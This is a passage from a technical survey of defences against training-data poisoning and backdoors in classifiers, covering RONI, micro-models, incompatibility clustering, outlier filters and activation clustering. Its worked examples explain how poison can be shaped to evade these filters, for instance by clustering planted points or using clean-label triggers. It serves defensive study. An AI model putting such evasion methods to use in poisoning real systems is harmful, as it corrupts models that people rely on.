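| Payl, lists | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

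Cretu and colleagues report a fivefold rise in average detection. Averaging the six rows gives the same result, a rise from about 17% to 87%. The gain was much larger for the Anagram sensor, whose detection rate rose from 0% to 100%, than for Payl, whose average rose from 35% to 75%.

False alarms rose in five of the six rows. The test traffic for www1 had about 775,000 packets, 99 of them attacks. Even at a false alarm rate of 0.10%, Anagram would have raised about 775 false alarms along with its 99 correct ones. Cretu and colleagues proposed sending the suspicious packets to a slower, closely monitored copy of the server to check whether they did any harm.

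The detection rates cover only the attacks the researchers knew about, mostly attempts to exploit forum software. They also measure the final sensor's performance, not the share of poisoned training packets that the vote removed.

### Attacks that last

An attacker who knows about the time slices can try to poison all of them. Cretu and colleagues simulated this by putting one known attack packet into every slice and into the traffic to be cleaned. With a threshold of 0.35, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the server.

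The researchers proposed that organisations share models of the traffic they had found abnormal. If a persistent attack has poisoned one site but another site has recognised it, the first can use the second's model to remove it. In the tests, the researchers poisoned one server at a time and gave it the other two servers' models of abnormal traffic. This restored detection to 100% on all three servers.

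One version of the remedy deleted every feature that the poisoned model shared with the others' abnormal models. It took less than half a minute but at least roughly doubled the false alarms, because traffic that is abnormal at one site can be normal at another. A slower version, which took between 11 and 33 minutes, rechecked the training packets and brought false alarms back to about their usual level.

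Sharing could fail if an attacker poisoned every site at once, though Cretu and colleagues thought this would take considerable resources. A dishonest member could also share a false model of abnormal traffic and cause the others to delete legitimate data. The researchers left that problem to future work.

An attack could appear in every slice of the training data and still be detected. In another test, Cretu and colleagues put 20 samples of malicious code into each of the 100 slices, using a program that disguises every copy differently. All the micro-models still classified 100 new samples as abnormal, because the samples had too little in common for a model trained on 20 of them to accept another as normal.

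### Testing the effect of one email

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) proposed a test called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. The test trains a model with and without a new example and rejects the example if including it makes the model noticeably worse.

They designed the test for SpamBayes, a filter that sorts email into spam, legitimate mail and "unsure". They were mainly concerned with the dictionary attack, which poisons the filter with spam-labelled emails containing a huge vocabulary. In one experiment, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when attack emails made up 1% of the training messages.

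To test a new email $Q$, RONI draws 20 training emails and 50 validation emails from the existing pool. It trains one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus $Q$, then compares them on the 50 validation emails. It repeats this with five random draws and averages the differences:

$$\text{impact}(Q) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\, c(T_i \cup \{Q\}, V_i) - c(T_i, V_i) \,\big],$$

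where $T_i$ and $V_i$ are the training and validation emails in draw $i$, and $c(T, V)$ is the number of emails in $V$ that a filter trained on $T$ classifies correctly. A large negative impact means that $Q$ does harm.

Using only 20 training emails makes the effect of a single message easier to measure, because one bad email can change many word scores in a set of 21 but might make no visible difference in a set of 10,000. The test also takes little compute, because the samples are small and SpamBayes learns mostly by counting words. Repeating the procedure for every photograph in a large image collection would take much more compute, and a neural network would learn very little from 20 photographs.

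Nelson and colleagues tested 120 ordinary spam emails and 105 dictionary-attack emails, 15 from each of seven variants. Training on any one of the attack emails made the filter classify at least 6.8 fewer legitimate validation emails correctly, on average. No ordinary spam email reduced that number by more than 4.4. A threshold between those values would catch every attack email in this sample and reject no ordinary spam. Nelson and colleagues described these results as preliminary, and the two groups might overlap in a larger sample.

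### Poison aimed at a future email

RONI could not distinguish ordinary spam from what Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack, which tries to block one message. For example, a company might want a customer's filter to discard a competitor's bid. The company's attack emails would contain words likely to appear in that bid, such as the names of the competitor's products and staff.

SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how many spam and legitimate emails contain it. Training on an attack email raises the scores of the words in that email and slightly lowers the scores of most others. If none of the 50 validation emails mentions the competitor's products, filters trained with and without the attack email will classify those 50 emails almost identically. The measured impact will be close to zero, even if the attack email makes the filter much more likely to discard the bid.

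The attacker does not need to know the exact wording of the target message. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack emails, each targeting one future message, to a mailbox of 5,000 emails. When the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 targets.

If the customer knew which message was at risk, adding similar messages to the validation set would help. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) tried adapting RONI to targeted attacks and designed StingRay, a clean-label attack whose poisoned examples closely resemble ordinary ones. Each example changes the model only slightly, but together they change its prediction for the target. Suciu and colleagues report that StingRay could get past micro-models, the original RONI and their adapted version.

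Testing examples one at a time can't reliably detect damage that depends on many of them. Suppose an attacker needs 50 emails to block a bid, and each email raises the bid's spam score by one point. A test with a five-point threshold would accept all 50. Testing all the emails from one sender together would measure their combined effect, if the defender can tell who sent them.

### Why cross-validation can miss a backdoor

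Ordinary cross-validation splits the data at random, which spreads the poison across all the folds. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to 150 of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 and labels them all "cat". Each of five folds will contain about 30 of the poisoned photographs, so every model trains on about 120 of them and may learn that the trigger means "cat". If it does, it will predict "cat" for the 30 it is tested on, which matches their false label.

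Whether this happens depends on how many poisoned images a model needs to learn the backdoor. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) used CIFAR-10 to test an attack that blends a faint picture into each poisoned photograph. The attack succeeded 69.7% of the time with 50 poisoned images, 81.4% with 100 and 89.0% with 150.

Drawing a straight line between the last two results gives a success rate of about 84% for 120 poisoned images. At that rate, about 25 of the 30 poisoned images in each fold would appear correctly labelled. Across all five folds, cross-validation would flag only about 23 of the 150 poisoned images.

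The same calculation for other numbers of folds gives:

| Folds | Poisoned images in each training part | Estimated attack success rate | Poisoned images flagged, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 76% | 37 |
| 3 | 100 | 81% | 28 |
| 5 | 120 | 84% | 23 |
| 10 | 135 | 87% | 20 |

These estimates are based on the results of Qi and colleagues, who did not run this cross-validation. The estimates assume that a model classifies held-out poisoned images as it does test images with the trigger, and that training on fewer clean images has little effect on the backdoor. Cross-validation would expose more of the poisoned images if the trigger were weaker.

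The few correct flags would also be hard to find. The models in this experiment classified about 92% of clean test images correctly. If the cross-validation models were equally accurate, they would wrongly flag about 8% of the clean training images, or more than 4,000. With five folds, only about one flagged image in 180 would be poisoned.

Using more folds makes the problem slightly worse, since each model trains on more of the poison. If a defender instead divided CIFAR-10 into 100 slices and trained a model on each, as Cretu and colleagues did with their traffic, each slice would have only one or two poisoned images, probably too few to teach the backdoor. But each slice would also have only about 50 photographs per class, too few to train an accurate classifier. A three-hour slice of traffic to www1, by contrast, had roughly 23,000 packets. Photographs also may not have timestamps that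 would let a defender keep an attacker's contributions together.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give a formal definition of how held-out predictions depend on the number of poisoned examples in training. For a feature $\phi$, such as a trigger or a cat's ears, they define

$$g_\phi(k) = \text{the average model output on held-out examples with } \phi,$$

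when exactly $k$ training examples have the feature. The output measures how strongly the model favours the given label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example, $g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$. To estimate these quantities for a simple backdoor, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, changed the labels of those images to one class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

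Under this definition, a trigger is a feature like any other. When Khaddaj and colleagues pasted pictures of hats onto photographs of cats, a model trained on them tended to classify other things with hats as cats. A held-out photograph of a cat in a hat would then support its label just as a photograph of a cat with visible ears would. Good held-out performance shows that a pattern recurs in the data, but an attacker can create such a pattern.

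### Groups that generalise only to themselves

Training on poisoned photographs helps a model predict the labels of other poisoned photographs, but it may not help with clean ones, and training on clean photographs does not teach the model that a trigger means "cat". This still distinguishes a backdoor from most useful features. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, by Jin, Sun and Rinard, uses the difference to divide the dataset into groups. The method needs neither a trusted set nor an estimate of how many examples are poisoned.

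The method starts from a measure called the expansion error. For two sets of examples $S$ and $T$, the defender pools them, trains a model on a random share $\alpha$ of the pool, and measures the model's error on $S$. Averaging over many random draws gives

$$\epsilon(S \mid T; \alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim S \cup T}\big[\text{error on } S \text{ of a model trained on } S'\big],$$

where $S'$ contains the share $\alpha$ of each class. When $T$ is empty, the result is the self-expansion error $\epsilon(S; \alpha)$, which is low if a random part of $S$ is enough to predict the whole.

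The set $T$ is incompatible with $S$ if adding it does not reduce the error on $S$:

$$\epsilon(S; \alpha) \le \epsilon(S \mid T; \alpha).$$

Suppose models trained on random quarters of a set of clean photographs misclassify 10% of the set. If adding more clean photographs to the pool lowers the error to 8%, the new photographs are compatible with the old ones. If adding poisoned photographs instead raises the error to 12%, the poisoned photographs are incompatible with the old ones.

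Jin, Sun and Rinard prove that a search for the lowest self-expansion error can separate incompatible data. Let a mixed set $S$ consist of clean examples $U$ and poisoned examples $V$. The total error on $S$ is the sum of the errors on its two parts, and incompatibility means that neither part benefits from the other. Leaving out $\alpha$, which stays the same throughout,

$$|S|\,\epsilon(S) = |U|\,\epsilon(U \mid V) + |V|\,\epsilon(V \mid U) \ge |U|\,\epsilon(U) + |V|\,\epsilon(V).$$

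So the error of the mixed set is at least the weighted average of the errors of its clean and poisoned parts. At least one part therefore has an error no higher than the mixed set's, and that part is smaller. This means the smallest set with the lowest possible error is entirely clean or entirely poisoned.

For example, let $U$ have 90 clean photographs with a self-expansion error of 10%, and let $V$ have 10 poisoned ones with an error of 5%. The mixture must have an error of at least 9.5%, so the search would select the poisoned photographs alone. The theorem guarantees an unmixed group, but it does not show whether that group is clean.

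### From the theorem to a filter

Trying every possible subset would take far too long, so the researchers use an approximation called Inverse Self-Paced Learning:

1. Start with the whole dataset as the current group.
2. Train a model on a random quarter of the current group.
3. Calculate the model's loss on every example in the dataset, a number that is high when the model gives the example's label a low probability. Average it with the losses from earlier rounds.
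4. Make the examples with the lowest losses the new current group, and repeat steps 2 to 4 with a smaller group each time until it reaches the desired size.
5. Set that group aside and start again with the remaining data.

On CIFAR-10, this splits the photographs into eight groups of about equal size. If the method works, most of the poison ends up in a few of them.

The defender then trains a model on each group and has it vote on the other groups, with votes from larger groups counting more. The vote is certain to identify the poison if every group is either all clean or all poisoned, more than half of all the examples are clean, and models from clean groups do better than guessing on other clean groups but not on poisoned ones. This resembles the micro-model vote, except that the algorithm has to gather the poison into a few groups, while Cretu and colleagues relied on the poison being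 concentrated in time.

The experiments used a less strict version. The researchers formed the groups three times, which gave 24 models for CIFAR-10, and had the models vote on each photograph separately. They kept a photograph if the most common prediction matched its label or if its loss was in the lower half of its class. A final round of training recovered some clean photographs that the vote had rejected.

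### Results on poisoned images

To check their central assumption, Jin, Sun and Rinard first added increasing amounts of poison to samples of clean CIFAR-10 photographs and measured the accuracy on the clean ones. Accuracy fell under every type of attack they tried, with small exceptions in individual cases. For example, when the attack added a trigger to airplanes and labelled them as birds, the model began to mistake ordinary airplanes for birds.

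They then tested the filter on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. Each scenario had a different combination of trigger, classes and amount of poison. They counted a defence as successful if adding the trigger changed the final model's classification from right to wrong on fewer than 1% of test images.

| Dataset | Attack | Successful defences |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small patch, one class relabelled as another | 22 of 24 |
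| CIFAR-10 | small patch, all other classes relabelled as one | 12 of 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | small patch, every class relabelled as another | 8 of 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | larger overlaid picture | 12 of 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | clean-label | 41 of 45 |
| GTSRB | small patch | 17 of 24 |
| GTSRB | larger overlaid picture | 22 of 24 |
| Total | | 134 of 165 |

In the first row's scenarios, the best of three earlier defences succeeded only 5 times out of 24.

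The total of 134 slightly overstates the filter's effect. The detailed results show at least 29 scenarios in which the attack stayed below the 1% limit with no defence. Of the attacks that did work, the filter stopped about 77%, compared with the headline 81%.

The filter also discarded many clean images. In one CIFAR-10 scenario, the attacker poisoned 250 photographs of horses, 5% of that class. The filter removed all but 2 of them, along with 3,729 clean photographs, so only about 6% of the images it removed were poisoned. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images typically fell from about 93% to 91%, while accuracy on GTSRB fell little or not at all.

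Stopping an attack did not always require high recall. In one clean-label scenario, the filter missed 219 of 500 poisoned photographs, but the attack's success rate still fell from 68.9% to 0.2%. The remaining poisoned photographs were apparently too few to implant the backdoor.

The filter did worse when there was more poison. It succeeded in 50 of 55 scenarios when the attacker had poisoned 5% of a class, but in only 36 of 55 at 20%. In one of the worst cases, it missed 981 of 1,000 poisoned bird photographs labelled "dog", and the attack succeeded 74% of the time.

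One possible reason is that larger amounts of poison are harder to confine. If 1,000 poisoned photographs were spread evenly over eight groups, each group would have 125, about as many as each model is trained on in the five-fold example. With 250 poisoned photographs, each group would have only about 31. The comparison is rough because the triggers differ, but it suggests how poison could corrupt most of the voters if the grouping fails.

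### Harder tests of incompatibility

Jin, Sun and Rinard tried to make the grouping fail with an adaptive attack. The simulated attacker ran the same algorithm on the clean data, then poisoned some photographs from every group it produced. The filter still succeeded in 20 of 24 scenarios, compared with 22 against the ordinary attack. But the attacker changed only which photographs it poisoned and kept the same kinds of triggers and false labels, so the poison remained incompatible with the clean data.

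A stronger attacker would make the poisoned examples useful for ordinary classification too. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that a suitable clean-label attack can violate the incompatibility assumption and remain undetected. The eight correctly labelled cats with yellow squares could form such an attack. They can teach a model to recognise cats as well as to associate the square with the label "cat", so adding them may improve its accuracy on clean photographs.

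The clean-label attacks in the main experiments were easier to separate in this respect, because the attackers had distorted the photographs to look more like other classes to a model. Even so, adding the distorted photographs to the training data improved accuracy on clean photographs of the poisoned class, and overall accuracy fell only because the model did worse on the other classes.

A further test used Sleeper Agent, a clean-label attack that makes subtle changes to training images and shows the trigger only after training. Under the attackers' original training settings, it succeeded 49.1% of the time on average. Under the defenders' usual settings, it succeeded only 4.5% of the time even without a filter, so little could be learned about the defence from that comparison. The defenders therefore filtered the data with their own settings and trained the final model with the attackers'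 settings. The success rate fell to 14.1%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained without the poisoned images.

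## Can distance and density tests find poisoned points?

Measuring where each example lies among the others takes less compute than training many models on parts of a dataset. Distance tests flag examples that are far from where their class usually lies, and density tests flag examples that have few others nearby. Both work directly on the data's features, such as the words in an email or the pixels in a photograph.

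### Five ways to score an example

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) compared five such tests. Each test scores an example with features $x$ and label $y$, and the defender discards examples that score above a threshold. Let $\mu_y$ be the centre of class $y$, the average of all examples with that label.

1. Distance to the class centre, $\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert$. An example with a high score is unlike the typical member of its class.
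2. Distance along the line between the two class centres, $|(\mu_1 - \mu_2) \cdot (x - \mu_y)|$. This score ignores any difference at right angles to that line. A high score means that the example is unusually far towards the other class, or unusually far away from it.
3. Training loss, $\ell(\hat\theta; x, y)$, where $\hat\theta$ is a model trained on the whole unfiltered dataset. A high loss means that the label conflicts with the pattern the model has learned. Unlike a held-out prediction, this score comes from a model that has already trained on the example.
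4. Distance from a low-rank subspace, $\lVert x - VV^\top x \rVert$. The columns of $V$ are the few directions in which the data extend furthest, which the defender finds with a standard calculation called singular-value decomposition. In ordinary email, certain words tend to appear together, so a few directions describe most messages fairly well. An email with an odd combination of words gets a high score.
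5. Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, $d_k(x)$. A high score means that the dataset contains few similar examples.

The nearest-neighbour score is also a density test. With $n$ examples and $d$ features, a standard estimate of the density around $x$ is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{k}{n \, c_d \, d_k(x)^d},$$

where $c_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The further away the k-th neighbour is, the lower the density. Flagging large distances therefore fits the formal definition of an anomaly as a low-density point.

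In all five tests, the defender uses the suspect dataset to define what is normal, and so computes the centres, the model, the subspace and the neighbours with the poison still in the data.

### One poisoned photograph

Suppose two numbers represent each photograph. Five cats are at (3, 1), (3, −1), (5, 1), (5, −1) and (4, 0), and five dogs are at the mirror images of these points, (−3, 1), (−3, −1), (−5, 1), (−5, −1) and (−4, 0). A linear classifier trained on these ten photographs separates the cats from the dogs with a vertical line halfway between the two groups.

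An attacker now adds one photograph at (−4, 3) and labels it "cat". Retraining on all eleven photographs tilts the line by 57 degrees. The classifier still gets the ten clean photographs right, but it would classify a new photograph at (2, −2) as a dog, although that point is on the cats' side of the original line.

The table compares the poisoned photograph's score on each test with the highest score of any clean photograph. The classifier's target output is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the loss is its squared error. The subspace is a single line through the origin, and $k$ is 3. The table gives the second score divided by the distance between the centres, which makes it an ordinary distance.

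| Test | Poisoned photograph | Highest clean score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Distance along the line between centres | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Training loss | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Distance from subspace | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Distance to third-nearest neighbour | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The poisoned photograph has the highest score on every test, so a defender who discards the top-scoring photograph restores the original line. The margin is fairly narrow on the nearest-neighbour test because the photograph lies close to the dogs and this version of the test ignores labels.

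A more extreme point can be harder to catch by its loss. If the attacker's photograph were at (−4, 6), it would be further from the cats' centre, the subspace and its neighbours, but its loss would fall from 0.77 to 0.12. Two of the clean photographs would have a higher loss, 0.33. A point that far out pulls the line so strongly towards itself that the model fits it well.

### Poison designed without regard to detection

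Early attacks on linear classifiers searched for the most damaging examples, limited only by the range of values each feature could take. These examples were often obvious outliers, as Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues pointed out in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018). They illustrated this with two classes of 25 random points each and one poisoned point. The damage grew as the poisoned point moved away from the genuine data, so it did the most harm at the edge of the permitted area, far from the other points in its class.

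This defence needs a small trusted set. The defender scores the trusted examples in each class and sets a threshold, such as the score that 99% of them fall below. The defender then discards every new example that scores above the threshold for its class. Poisoned examples cannot change what counts as normal unless the attacker has also poisoned the trusted set.

Paudice and colleagues tested several scores. One was the distance to the fifth-nearest trusted example. Another was the distance to the nearest of 20 randomly chosen trusted examples, which takes very little computing. A third, the local outlier factor, compares the density around an example with the density around its neighbours, so it does not automatically penalise examples in naturally sparse regions.

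They trained the classifier on 200 emails with 54 features each from Spambase, a collection of spam and legitimate email, and on 800 MNIST images of 784 pixels, where it had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They set aside equal numbers of trusted examples for the detector. The table gives the share of test examples that the final classifier got wrong, averaged over ten random splits of the data, with the threshold at 99%.

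| Filter | Spambase, no poison | Spambase, 20% poison | MNIST, no poison | MNIST, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 19.5% | 3.7% | 39.1% |
| Fifth-nearest neighbour | 11.4% | 11.4% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Nearest of 20 random examples | 11.3% | 11.6% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Local outlier factor | 11.1% | 11.1% | 4.1% | 7.9% |

On Spambase, the fifth-nearest-neighbour filter gave the same average error at every level of poisoning from 0% to 20%, so it apparently removed all the poisoned points that would have raised the error. On MNIST, it prevented most of the increase in error, but the error was still nearly twice what it was without poison.

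A stricter threshold did not always help. When Paudice and colleagues lowered the local outlier factor's threshold from 99% to 90% to discard more examples, the error on poisoned MNIST data rose from 7.9% to 15.5%. They attribute the local outlier factor's weaker results on MNIST to the difficulty of estimating density when there are many features. Each image has 784 pixels, so 800 trusted images leave almost all of the space empty.

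### Flipped labels are harder to detect

An attacker who can change only the labels has less freedom to do damage, but every planted example has the features of a real one. Paudice and colleagues also tested this kind of attack by randomly flipping labels in Spambase. With 20% poison, the error was 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with the filter based on 20 random trusted examples, which undid a little under half of the damage.

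Without a filter, the attack designed for maximum damage raised the error to 19.5%, more than label flipping did. The filter cut the error from that attack to 11.6%, which was lower than the error from label flipping with the same filter in place. Ranking attacks by the harm they do to an unprotected model can therefore mislead a defender about which ones to worry about.

When the attacker instead flipped the labels that conflicted most with a model trained on clean data, the filter limited the damage on MNIST but gave little protection on Spambase. Paudice and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off between doing damage and avoiding detection.

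### Poison designed to pass the tests

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang also found that sanitization defeated the earlier attacks they tried, none of which was designed to evade filters. They then designed three attacks that got past filters based on nearest neighbours, training loss and singular-value decomposition. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error of a spam classifier trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, which the classifier sorted into positive and negative, it raised the error from 12% to 29%.

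A defender with a clean test set would notice the drop in accuracy, but could not tell from it which 3% of the emails caused it. Some datasets resisted these attacks, and for certain datasets researchers can calculate an upper bound on the damage that any poison could do after outlier removal.

### Planted points that make one another look normal

One reason the filters fail is that they expect poisoned examples to be isolated. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the attacker adds four photographs at (−4, 3) instead of one, all labelled "cat". Recomputing the scores gives:

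| Test | Poisoned photographs | Highest clean score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Distance along the line between centres | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Training loss | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Distance from subspace | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Distance to third-nearest neighbour | 0 | 2.0 |

A clean photograph now has the highest score on every test, so a defender who discards the top-scoring photograph would remove a clean one and keep all four fakes.

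The four poisoned photographs are in the same position as before, but they are each other's nearest neighbours, so their nearest-neighbour distance is zero. They have also moved the cats' centre from (4, 0) to about (0.4, 1.3) and pulled the subspace towards themselves, and the model has learned to predict their labels. A trusted set would prevent this particular failure, because the poisoned photographs are 8.5 from the centre of the five genuine cats, and no genuine cat is more than 1.4 from it.

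Four poisoned photographs out of 14 is a much larger share than the 3% that Koh and colleagues needed. With only two features, a few points can't do much harm without standing out. An attacker can hide harmful points more easily in data with thousands of features.

### Influential points that are not extreme

The tests also assume that an influential example must look extreme, which becomes less reliable as the number of features grows. Suppose each email has 10,000 features that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary email then lies about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ from the centre of its class, because thousands of small differences add up.

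A poisoned email could lie at the same distance from the centre as an ordinary one but differ from it in only one direction, by 100 standard deviations. The class-centre test would treat the two emails alike. Across the dataset, the ordinary emails' differences mostly cancel out, but the poisoned emails' differences add up because they share a direction. If such emails made up 3% of the class, they would move its average by three standard deviations in that direction.

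Adding other tests may not solve the problem. The group extends so far in the chosen direction that singular-value decomposition would probably pick it out as one of the main directions in the data. The subspace test would then treat that direction as normal. The test along the line between the centres would expose the group only if the chosen direction lay largely along that line.

Backdoors can exploit the same weakness on a smaller scale. A yellow square in the corner of a photograph changes only a few pixels, so the photograph stays about as far from the average cat photograph as before.

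### Why two points can be enough

Koh and colleagues prove that poisoned points do not have to be varied to do the most damage possible. Their theorem applies to a two-class linear classifier trained with a common loss, such as hinge or logistic loss. It assumes that the filter accepts every point inside a region that is fixed in advance and convex for each class, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

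Under these conditions, any model that an attacker can produce with accepted poison is also attainable with no more poison placed at just two points, one for each class. (The theorem allows fractional copies of a point.)

The hinge loss shows why. With labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$ and model weights $\theta$, it is

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = \max(0,\ 1 - y\,\theta \cdot x).$$

An example with zero loss has no effect on the weights. An example with a positive loss pushes them in the direction $yx$. If $m$ poisoned examples have the same label and all have positive losses, their combined push is

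$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} y x_i = m\, y\, \bar{x},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is their average. So $m$ copies of the average example would push the weights exactly as far. The filter would accept those copies, because the average of points in a convex region is also in the region. Their loss would be positive too, since it equals the average loss of the original examples.

If the defender fixes the centres, the model and the subspace in advance, the first four of the five tests have convex acceptance regions. The nearest-neighbour test's region is generally not convex, because points in two separate clusters can pass while points in the gap between them fail. But repeated points pass this test especially easily, since each copy has other copies beside it.

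In practice, the acceptance regions also move, because the defender usually computes them from data that include the poison, so the theorem describes a simplified filter. It still shows that an attacker doesn't need many different kinds of example, some of which would be bound to look strange. Deleting exact duplicates would not fully solve the problem, because slightly different examples can have the same average as the duplicates and so the same combined effect.

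### Searching for points that are too close together

Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, studied Beta Poisoning, an attack that lowers accuracy by making it impossible for a linear classifier to separate the classes. They noticed that the planted examples lie very close together, near the centre of one class, but have the label of the other. They therefore reversed the usual nearest-neighbour test and searched for examples that were crowded together.

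They proposed four defences based on these two signs:

- The proximity test flags an example if its average distance to its nearest neighbours is unusually small.
- The neighbourhood test looks at the most common label among an example's nearest neighbours, then at the most common label among twice as many. It flags the example if the two differ, as happens when a small group with one label sits inside a larger class.
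- The clustering test looks for a tight group near the centre of the wrong class.
- The mean-distance test looks for the same thing with a distance threshold instead of clustering.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the proximity and mean-distance tests found every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. The clustering test did equally well on MNIST and almost as well on CIFAR-10. The neighbourhood test had lower precision, perhaps because clean examples near a class boundary can also have different majority classes in their smaller and larger neighbourhoods.

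The proximity test would also find the four photographs at (−4, 3). Their average distance to their three nearest neighbours is 0, while the averages for the clean photographs are between 1.4 and 1.8. The ordinary nearest-neighbour test gave these four photographs the lowest scores in the dataset, which ranked them as the least suspicious.

Gulciftci and Gursoy designed these tests after studying the output of one attack, so the perfect scores don't show how well the tests would work against other attacks. An attacker who knew about the proximity test could spread out the planted examples to match the spacing of the genuine ones.

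The number of neighbours also matters. By default, the proximity test averages the distances to the nearest 10% of the dataset, which is 1,000 neighbours in a set of 10,000 examples. If an attacker planted 50 examples in one spot, each would have only 49 unusually close neighbours among the 1,000, which would lower its average distance by less than 5%.

A test for crowding might also flag genuine data that crowds together, such as the many duplicate pages in RVL-CDIP. A defender could check flagged groups by hand, which should be quicker than checking scattered examples because the examples in each group are similar.

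### Beyond linear classifiers

The two-point theorem does not carry over directly to neural networks. Its proof relies on a linear model, where averaging several examples also averages their effects. The average of two photographs is a blurred double image, and a neural network may respond to it quite differently from either original. Koh and colleagues left models with non-convex losses, such as neural networks, as an open problem.

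That does not mean the filters are safer for such models. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested linear models and neural networks on regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class. For instance, a manufacturer might use sensor readings to predict when a machine will need repair.

Their attacks balance damage to the model against the risk of detection. The simulated attacker knows the training data and the type of model but not which defence the victim uses. This attacker knows less than an adaptive one, but the attacks still got past the leading defences.

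Some earlier defences closely resemble the five tests. TRIM repeatedly trains a model and keeps the examples with the lowest losses. SEVER applies singular-value decomposition to the examples' gradients, which describe how each example would change the model, rather than to their features. TRIM and many of the other defences depend on an estimate of the share of examples that are poisoned, and a wrong estimate can make the model worse even when there is no attack.

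In some cases, a model trained with one of the defences did worse than a model with no protection. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 sensor readings are poisoned, and a filter discards the 100 readings that fit its model worst. If the poisoned readings have already skewed the model's fit towards them, the discarded readings may all be genuine. The poisoned share then rises from 10% to 11%, and the filter has removed readings that could have counteracted the poisoned ones.

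Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that researchers should also consider attackers who control a large share of the data. Many of an organisation's sensors may come from one supplier and have the same security flaw, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise others with little extra effort. The attacker can then alter many readings slightly instead of a few drastically, so no single reading needs to be an outlier.

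Their own defence, BayesClean, accounts for the model's uncertainty. A Bayesian regression model gives each prediction a range as well as a value, and the range is wider where there is less training data. BayesClean rejects examples according to where they fall within that range, and the defender does not have to estimate how many are poisoned. For example, a reading 8 degrees above the prediction would be suspicious if the predicted error were about 2 degrees, but unremarkable if it were about 10.

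Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report that BayesClean improves on earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and there are many poisoned points. Because it judges examples against the model's uncertainty, it should also keep some rare but genuine readings that a fixed threshold would discard. The same tolerance would make poisoned points hardest to detect where genuine data are scarce.

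## How does clustering inside a trained model find backdoor examples?

Suppose an attacker adds yellow squares to some photographs of dogs and labels them "cat". Distance tests on pixels can miss a square because it changes so little of the photograph, but a network trained on these photographs may give it much more weight. The network learns to classify real cats by features such as their ears, and the planted dogs by the square, so the two groups probably have different representations even though they get the same label. A defender can therefore train a model on the suspect data, look for two groups of representations within one class, and then discard the model.

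Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, measured how well a trigger works on its own. They added 200 images with a trigger to the GTSRB traffic-sign data, making up 0.5% of the training set. All 200 came from one class and had the same false label. The trained models gave that label to 54.6% of trigger-carrying images from all classes. When the researchers pasted the trigger onto random pictures that belonged to no class, the figure was 98.7%. The models had apparently learned to link the trigger to the label largely independently of the rest of the picture.

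Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) suggest in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that a network learns to amplify the trigger's signal as it passes through the layers, because the trigger predicts the label so well. Their detection method failed on raw pixels but worked on many of the later layers.

### Activation clustering

In 2018, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed a method based on this difference in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. It needs no trusted set and has six steps:

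1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through the network and record its activations, the outputs of the units in the last hidden layer.
3. Separate the examples by class.
4. Within each class, reduce each list of activations to ten numbers. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently of one another.
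5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The fourth step reduces the activations to ten numbers because distances become less informative in high dimensions, where near and far points are almost equally far away. Reducing them to six or fourteen numbers worked about as well.

Since k-means finds two clusters even in a clean class, Chen and colleagues tested three ways of deciding whether one of them is poison.

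The way to spot a poisoned cluster that takes the least compute is to compare the clusters' sizes. If 15% of a class is poisoned and the clustering works, the smaller cluster holds about 15% of the examples, whereas a clean class tends to split more evenly. The defender decides in advance what share of a class an attacker could have poisoned, and flags any cluster no bigger than that.

Another is the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well clusters fit the data. For each point $x$, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the points in the other cluster. Then

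$$s(x) = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

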